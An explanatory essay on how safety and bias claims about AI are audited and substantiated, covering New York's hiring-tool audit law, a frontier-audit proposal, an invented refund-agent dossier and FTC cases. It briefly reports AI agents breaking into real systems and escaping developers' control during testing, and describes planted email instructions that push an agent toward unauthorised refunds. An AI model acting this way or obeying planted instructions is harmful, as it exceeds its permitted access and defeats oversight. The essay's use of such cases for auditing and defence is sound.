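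When a tool scores candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply and 50 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, the best possible. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they all belong to group A, nobody from group B gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, an AI auditing company, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

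The law also leaves auditors much to decide. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't settle whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Auditors must also decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine different things and both produce a "bias audit".

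Auditors have used this freedom in different ways. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a group of auditors added checks of governance and risk to the required comparison of groups because they considered a purely mathematical view of bias too narrow. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), the audit firm Eticas describes a "lite" version of its auditing software that costs a fraction of a manual audit. Cheaper audits may persuade more employers to comply, but a buyer who sees only the words "bias audit" can't tell which kind the employer bought.

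Few employers published anything at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

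These percentages don't measure how many employers broke the law, because many may not have used a tool the law covers. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that calls the score one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit. Outsiders then can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

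Nearly all the published audits in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level that the four-fifths rule treats as acceptable. The tools may have performed well by this measure, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools, decided that the law didn't apply, or not published their audits. The published audits alone can't show which.

### The city's checks on the audits

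The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If the department's one case is among the 17, it missed at least 16. This shows that the department's review was unlikely to fail a company. It doesn't show that half the companies broke the law, because the 17 are potential problems rather than proven violations, and one company may account for several.

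The department's other way to learn of violations was through complaints, which also worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt also cite incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement.

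The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the hiring tools. Demonstrations would let inspectors observe the tools they are supposed to judge. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, and it expects tougher enforcement across many areas of consumer and worker protection. This forecast doesn't show that the department has become better at reading bias audits.

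New York's law is reasonably good for openness, since it makes employers publish results they would otherwise keep private. But its consequences are weak, and almost no one could have failed the city's own review of the audits. The audits still aren't all theatre. An auditor who calculates an impact ratio of 0.4 has found a real disparity between groups, and an employer may well act on it.

### A proposal for stronger audits

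New York's auditors mainly compare a hiring tool's results across groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a much more intrusive audit for the developers of the most advanced AI. Auditors would use non-public information to check a company's claims about safety and security. They would examine its information security, its decision-making and the AI it uses internally, as well as the models it sells.

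The proposal grades audits by how much an auditor takes on trust.

| Level | What the auditors do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company provides and reach conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
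| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access as the level and scope of the audit increased. They might see inside the models, study training processes, read governance records, interview staff and learn how the company divides its computing power. A few members of the audit team could go to the company's premises to read the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement.

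This access matters because a company can mislead an auditor without forging anything. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests, fails three and hands over only the seven it passed. The auditor will find those seven results accurate. The auditor might discover the missing three by checking records of computing use or interviewing the engineer who ran the tests. Brundage and colleagues make the same complaint about assessments that rely on public information, which seldom reveals whether a company withheld or softened bad results.

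Under the proposal, auditors would also disclose their financial relationships, and standard contracts would stop companies from seeking out a lenient firm. People moving between audit firms and AI companies would have to wait before switching. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. If the shop's supplier updated the model in April, that would cancel the March result or at least flag it for review, whereas a dated certificate might stay on the shop's website until the following March.

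Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. New York's experience supports their case, because the problems with the city's reviews became public only after another office repeated the work.

No company has to follow the proposal, and some of its authors work for organisations that would gain from it. Two are from AIUC and others are from METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Each author does not necessarily agree with every claim in it. Auditors know most about what access they lack, but they may also overestimate the value of more auditing.

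The levels are also meant for developers of frontier models, not deployers. Even an AAL-2 audit of the shop's supplier wouldn't show whether the shop had given its agent too much authority over refunds. AIUC similarly argues to financial regulators that a provider's certificates don't show that a bank has configured its own agent properly. It wants an assessor to examine the agent as deployed, including its tools, permissions, limits and human oversight.

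### What procedures achieve anyway

Defenders of audits and certificates can argue that the procedure does good even when the check itself is weak. It may build a company's ability to manage risk, discourage carelessness and leave records for later use.

Audits and certificates could plausibly make companies better at managing safety. To meet AIUC-1, the shop would have to name a person responsible for approving each kind of change to its agent and write a plan for dealing with harmful failures. Whatever the tests found, this would be an improvement if nobody had decided who may switch the agent off. Eticas says that its audits help clients reduce errors in their products as well as meet the New York law. That may be true, but Eticas is describing a service it sells. Companies can also learn to produce the right paperwork without improving safety. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy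 some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society, and advises buyers to ask what tests support them.

Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught. New York can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. Suppose the city reviews one employer in 100 (an invented figure) and notices one problem in 17, as it did among the 32 companies. The chance of a fine is then 1 in 1,700, and the expected fine is about $322, almost certainly less than the price of an audit. Many employers obey the law without calculating the odds, but a company inclined to ignore it had little reason to worry in the law's first two years. If better reviews caught 16 problems in 17, the expected fine would rise to about $5,150 without any increase in the daily penalty.

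Private checks can also deter carelessness. A vendor that expects an outside tester every three months has a reason to keep its agent up to standard between visits if a bad result would mean losing its certificate or paying a higher premium. Public figures on how many vendors have lost a certificate would help buyers judge how strong that reason is.

The evidence is strongest for keeping records. Anthropic kept records of its test runs, and by searching them months later it found that its models had broken into real systems. One red team published attacks in full, which gave other researchers material for their own tests. AIUC asks for logs of what an agent did, which tools it used and who approved its actions, and advises regulators not to rely on a model's written reasoning instead. With such logs, the shop could trace a wrong refund to the email that prompted it, even if the agent had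 given an innocent reason.

But records help only if somebody reads them carefully. New York City staff reviewed 32 public audit summaries and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same documents and found at least 17, without needing new powers over employers or access to the hiring tools.

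## How to check or word the claim that an agent was tested for safety

A buyer can find out what "tested for safety" means for a particular agent by asking for the evidence and checking it in a fixed order. Whoever writes the claim can use the same steps.

| Step | Choices | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm | One specific harm, or several with separate evidence for each | The vendor can only say "unsafe behaviour" |
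| 2. Identify the exact system tested | The model alone, the agent in a test setup, or the agent as the buyer will run it | The record gives a product name but no version, tools or permissions |
| 3. Obtain the instrument | All the test items and scoring rules, a sample under a confidentiality agreement, or only a description | Nobody can describe a result that would count as a failure |
| 4. Check the match with deployment | For each difference, test it, remove it or explain why it doesn't matter | The vendor says that an update "only made it better" |
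| 5. Compute the uncertainty | Count every run as a separate trial, or only every scenario | The vendor gives a percentage but not the number of trials |
| 6. Ask who tested and what would have counted as failure | The vendor, an outsider it pays, the buyer or a public body | Nobody set a limit before seeing the results |
| 7. Set an expiry date and conditions for retesting | A date, a list of changes, continuous checks or a mixture | The website shows a badge with no date |

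### An invented dossier

In this invented example, a furniture retailer wants an agent that reads customers' emails and pays refunds. A vendor's website describes its refund agent as "tested for safety". The retailer asks for the evidence in December 2026 and receives four items:

- a benchmark score from the developer of the underlying model, which refused 97% of harmful requests in a chat
- the record of a test in May, when the vendor's engineers ran the agent on 60 scenarios with planted instructions, five times each, and it paid no unauthorised refund
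- a SOC 2 report for the year to June
- release notes showing that the vendor moved the agent to a newer model in September

The retailer worries that a stranger's email could get the agent to pay a refund the company doesn't owe. It would need separate evidence on whether the agent leaks customer data or rejects valid claims. Before looking at any results, the retailer should also decide how much harm it can accept. Suppose it expects 500 planted instructions a year, caps each refund at £200 and can tolerate losing £1,000 a year. Then at most 1,000 / (500 × 200), or 1%, of the instructions can succeed.

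The second step shows that the benchmark covers a model, the scenarios cover the agent as it was in May, and the SOC 2 report covers the vendor's company. None of them covers the agent now on sale. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part, such as a model, as enough to judge the whole.

When the retailer asks for all 60 scenarios, the vendor refuses because attackers could practise on them. This is a fair reason, and the two companies agree that the retailer will read ten scenarios, the scoring script and the logs in confidence. The retailer picks the ten, since the vendor might pick its best. The script counts any refund without a valid claim as a failure. The logs show that the agent paid several valid claims from the same test account, so it could have paid invalid ones too. The retailer has no such detail about the developer's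 benchmark, where a different scorer might have produced a very different score.

All ten scenarios are plain-text emails, but the retailer's customers also send photographs of damaged furniture, and a photograph can contain written instructions. The retailer can ask for a test with photographs, or keep photographs away from the agent until someone runs that test. The vendor also needs to repeat the test on the new model, because the dossier contains no evidence about whether the update made the agent more or less safe.

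### From no failures to a decision

For a test without failures, the formula's 95% upper bound on the failure rate depends on how many trials are independent. If all 300 runs are independent, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 1.0%. If only the 60 scenarios are independent, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. The first bound would just meet the retailer's limit, but the retailer should use the second unless the vendor can show that repeating a scenario adds much information.

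At a 4.9% failure rate, the retailer could lose about £4,900 a year. To get the bound below 1%, the vendor would need 299 different scenarios without a failure. Or the retailer could require human approval for refunds above £40, which would reduce the loss to £980 if the reviewers catch the invalid ones. These calculations assume that real attacks resemble the test scenarios.

The vendor's own engineers ran the test, so the retailer asks how many times they ran it and what result would have stopped the release. An agent that fails 5% of such scenarios has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60. If the engineers had tried ten fresh sets of 60 and reported only the best, the chance of reporting a set with no failures would have been 38%.

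In this case the vendor answers that it ran the test once and had set no limit. The result still counts as evidence, but nobody knows whether three failures would have delayed the release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. The retailer can do something similar by writing 20 scenarios of its own, which could reveal a failure worth knowing about, though 20 clean results would prove little.

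The last step is to decide how long a result stays valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance; automated monitoring for things that change fast, such as a system's configuration; and extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents. The retailer could rerun the refund agent's tests after any change to the model, instructions, tools or refund limit, and add scenarios when a new kind of attack appears. It might also let every result lapse after six months, though that number is a matter of judgement. Under these rules, the May result lapsed in September.

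### A sentence the evidence supports

| Item | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model refused most of one set of harmful requests, according to one scorer | Whether the agent pays refunds it shouldn't |
| 60 scenarios, five runs each | The May version paid no unauthorised refund, and its failure rate in similar scenarios was unlikely to exceed 4.9% | Photographs, other kinds of attack and the current version |
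| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm examined the vendor's general controls, such as who can read customer data | What the agent does with an email |
| Release notes | The vendor has changed the agent since the test | Whether the change made it safer |

Four documents may look like four pieces of evidence about refunds, but only the test in May is direct evidence, and it has lapsed. The vendor could replace "tested for safety" with this:

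> In May 2026, our engineers tested this refund agent on 60 scenarios in which emails told it to pay invalid refunds. They ran each scenario five times, and the agent paid none of the refunds. We have since changed the underlying model and have not repeated the test.

The vendor will probably dislike the last sentence, but can remove it by repeating the test on the current version. If that version also pays no invalid refunds, the vendor could update the date and add that the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 4.9%.

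The retailer's managers have a decision to make, so they need a different sentence, such as "The evidence doesn't yet show that the agent would keep losses below £1,000 a year."

### When a claim is deceptive

A vendor that keeps "tested for safety" on its website may also have a legal problem. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled, and it treats claims that significantly involve safety as material.

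Even a literally true claim can be deceptive, because the FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives. If reasonable readers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The invented vendor might be liable for printing "tested for safety" beside "SOC 2" if retailers concluded that accountants had tested the agent. Accurate small print may not make up for a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline.

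The FTC also considers the audience. It judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so a phrase that security engineers would understand correctly could still mislead small shop owners. But sellers aren't responsible for every foolish reading. The policy statement quotes an earlier decision, which found that advertising "Danish pastry" made elsewhere isn't deceptive just because a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark.

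A company also needs substantiation, which means a reasonable basis for an objective claim before it makes the claim. According to a second policy statement, from the FTC (1984), a company that says "tests prove" something must have at least the level of support it advertises. If an advertisement doesn't refer to any particular level of support, the amount a company needs depends on:

- the type of claim and the product
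- the consequences if the claim is false and the benefits if it is true
- the cost of getting the evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable

A false claim about an agent that pays refunds could be expensive, and running another 60 scenarios would probably cost little, so the standard should probably be fairly high.

A company that makes a claim before testing it has broken the law even if later tests confirm the claim, although the FTC may then decide not to bring a case. Approval from an industry's self-regulation group doesn't automatically protect a company, and a private certificate may not either.

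A reasonable buyer could well take "tested for safety" to mean that the agent on sale passed some relevant tests. The hypothetical vendor has no such test for its current version. But neither policy statement deals with AI agents, so it is uncertain how the FTC or a court would interpret the phrase.

### Workado's 98%

The FTC has applied these rules to AI products. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the complaint alleged that the underlying model could accurately classify only academic text, while Workado's users submitted marketing text. The model was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text.

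Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the complaint as alleging that Workado hadn't built or trained the model. The complaint also alleged that Workado had never tested whether the detector was equally accurate on the kind of text its users typically submit. A vendor that advertises its own agent using a model developer's benchmark is in much the same position.

The FTC broadened even the 53% figure when it passed it on. Its press release gives 53% as the accuracy rate on "general-purpose content", and one of its directors says that the product "did no better than a coin toss". If the 53% covers only AI-written texts, the comparison with a coin depends on how the tool handles human writing. A detector that catches 53 of 100 AI texts and wrongly flags 5 of 100 human ones classifies 148 of 200 texts correctly, or 74%. Neither reading supports a claim of 98% for all types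 of text.

Under a final order the FTC approved in August 2025, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. According to the FTC's analysis of the proposed order, the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and Workado must post a description of it on its web pages within a day of making a claim. CyberScoop reports that, in practice, Workado will have to repeat its tests as newer AI models appear. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

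The order settled allegations, and Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, so the case is evidence of what the FTC will challenge but not of what a court would decide.

The FTC reached a similar settlement over a fairness claim with IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company had no evidence for its claim of "zero gender or racial bias", and finalised the settlement order in January 2025. Even a gap of zero on one fairness metric would not have been enough evidence for that claim.

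### The inquiries of 2026

In summer 2026 the FTC began an investigation that includes the safety practices of leading AI companies. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about potential consumer protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each company received a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands, but didn't name them.

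The FTC subpoenaed marketing materials as well as safety records, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew, though that may not be its aim. A subpoena is not an accusation, and by early December 2026 the FTC had apparently filed no complaint and announced no finding against either company in this investigation.

Buyers also can't conclude much from the lack of public action against smaller vendors. In its 1984 statement, the FTC said it expected to keep most investigations of advertising evidence private until they were complete.

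California's Attorney General sued OpenAI under state law on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances to customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

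The July attack almost certainly happened, since METR's investigators studied it at OpenAI. The court hearing the lawsuit has not ruled on whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading. "We test in a secure environment" is itself a safety claim, and a buyer can ask for evidence of it.

### Lost sales and too much detail

Precise claims can lose customers. A vendor that admits it hasn't repeated its test may have to compete with one that promises to block every attack. The first vendor should lose some of those sales, including the one to a retailer that needs a failure rate below 1%. But careful wording can't stop some buyers from choosing a worse agent with a bolder slogan.

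Buyers can make it easier for vendors to be honest by sending them all the same form, with spaces for the number of scenarios, the number of failures and the date of the last test. Buyers also have to interpret the answers correctly. Many would probably prefer a vendor that reports no failures in 60 scenarios to one that reports one failure in 600, though the second has much stronger evidence. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9% for the first vendor and 0.8% for the second.

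Precise claims can also overwhelm buyers with detail, so the replacement for "tested for safety" is only three sentences long. The full record can go in a separate document. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardized reports that cover scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Outsiders could get a summary, while boards and executives would get the full version.

US law doesn't require an advertisement to include every useful fact either. The FTC says an omission isn't always deceptive, even if the missing information would have helped consumers. The short version should contain the limits that would change a buyer's mind. For the invented vendor, these include the model update but not the text of all 60 scenarios.

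It is less certain how much a clearer report helps people judge a system. Brundage and colleagues argue for clear reports but don't test their effect on readers. Two studies of other tools provide indirect evidence, though neither tested a statement of scope. Xuan and colleagues found that people were much worse at judging what an accurate explanation left open than what it showed, so readers may need somebody to state the limits. The business team that Passi and Jackson observed refused even a pilot after receiving numbers with almost no context.

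Some companies go further and write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. In the invented example, this structure should make it easier to notice that no evidence connects the May version with the current one. But a long, orderly document could reassure people who never check the steps, as a dashboard reassured one participant in the fairness toolkit study.

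A vendor can test its wording cheaply by showing the three sentences to ten retailers and asking whether the result applies to the current version and whether the agent could still pay an invalid refund. Even ten people would probably reveal a common misreading. Their answers could also matter legally, because the FTC considers consumer surveys useful for finding out how much evidence people expect behind a claim.
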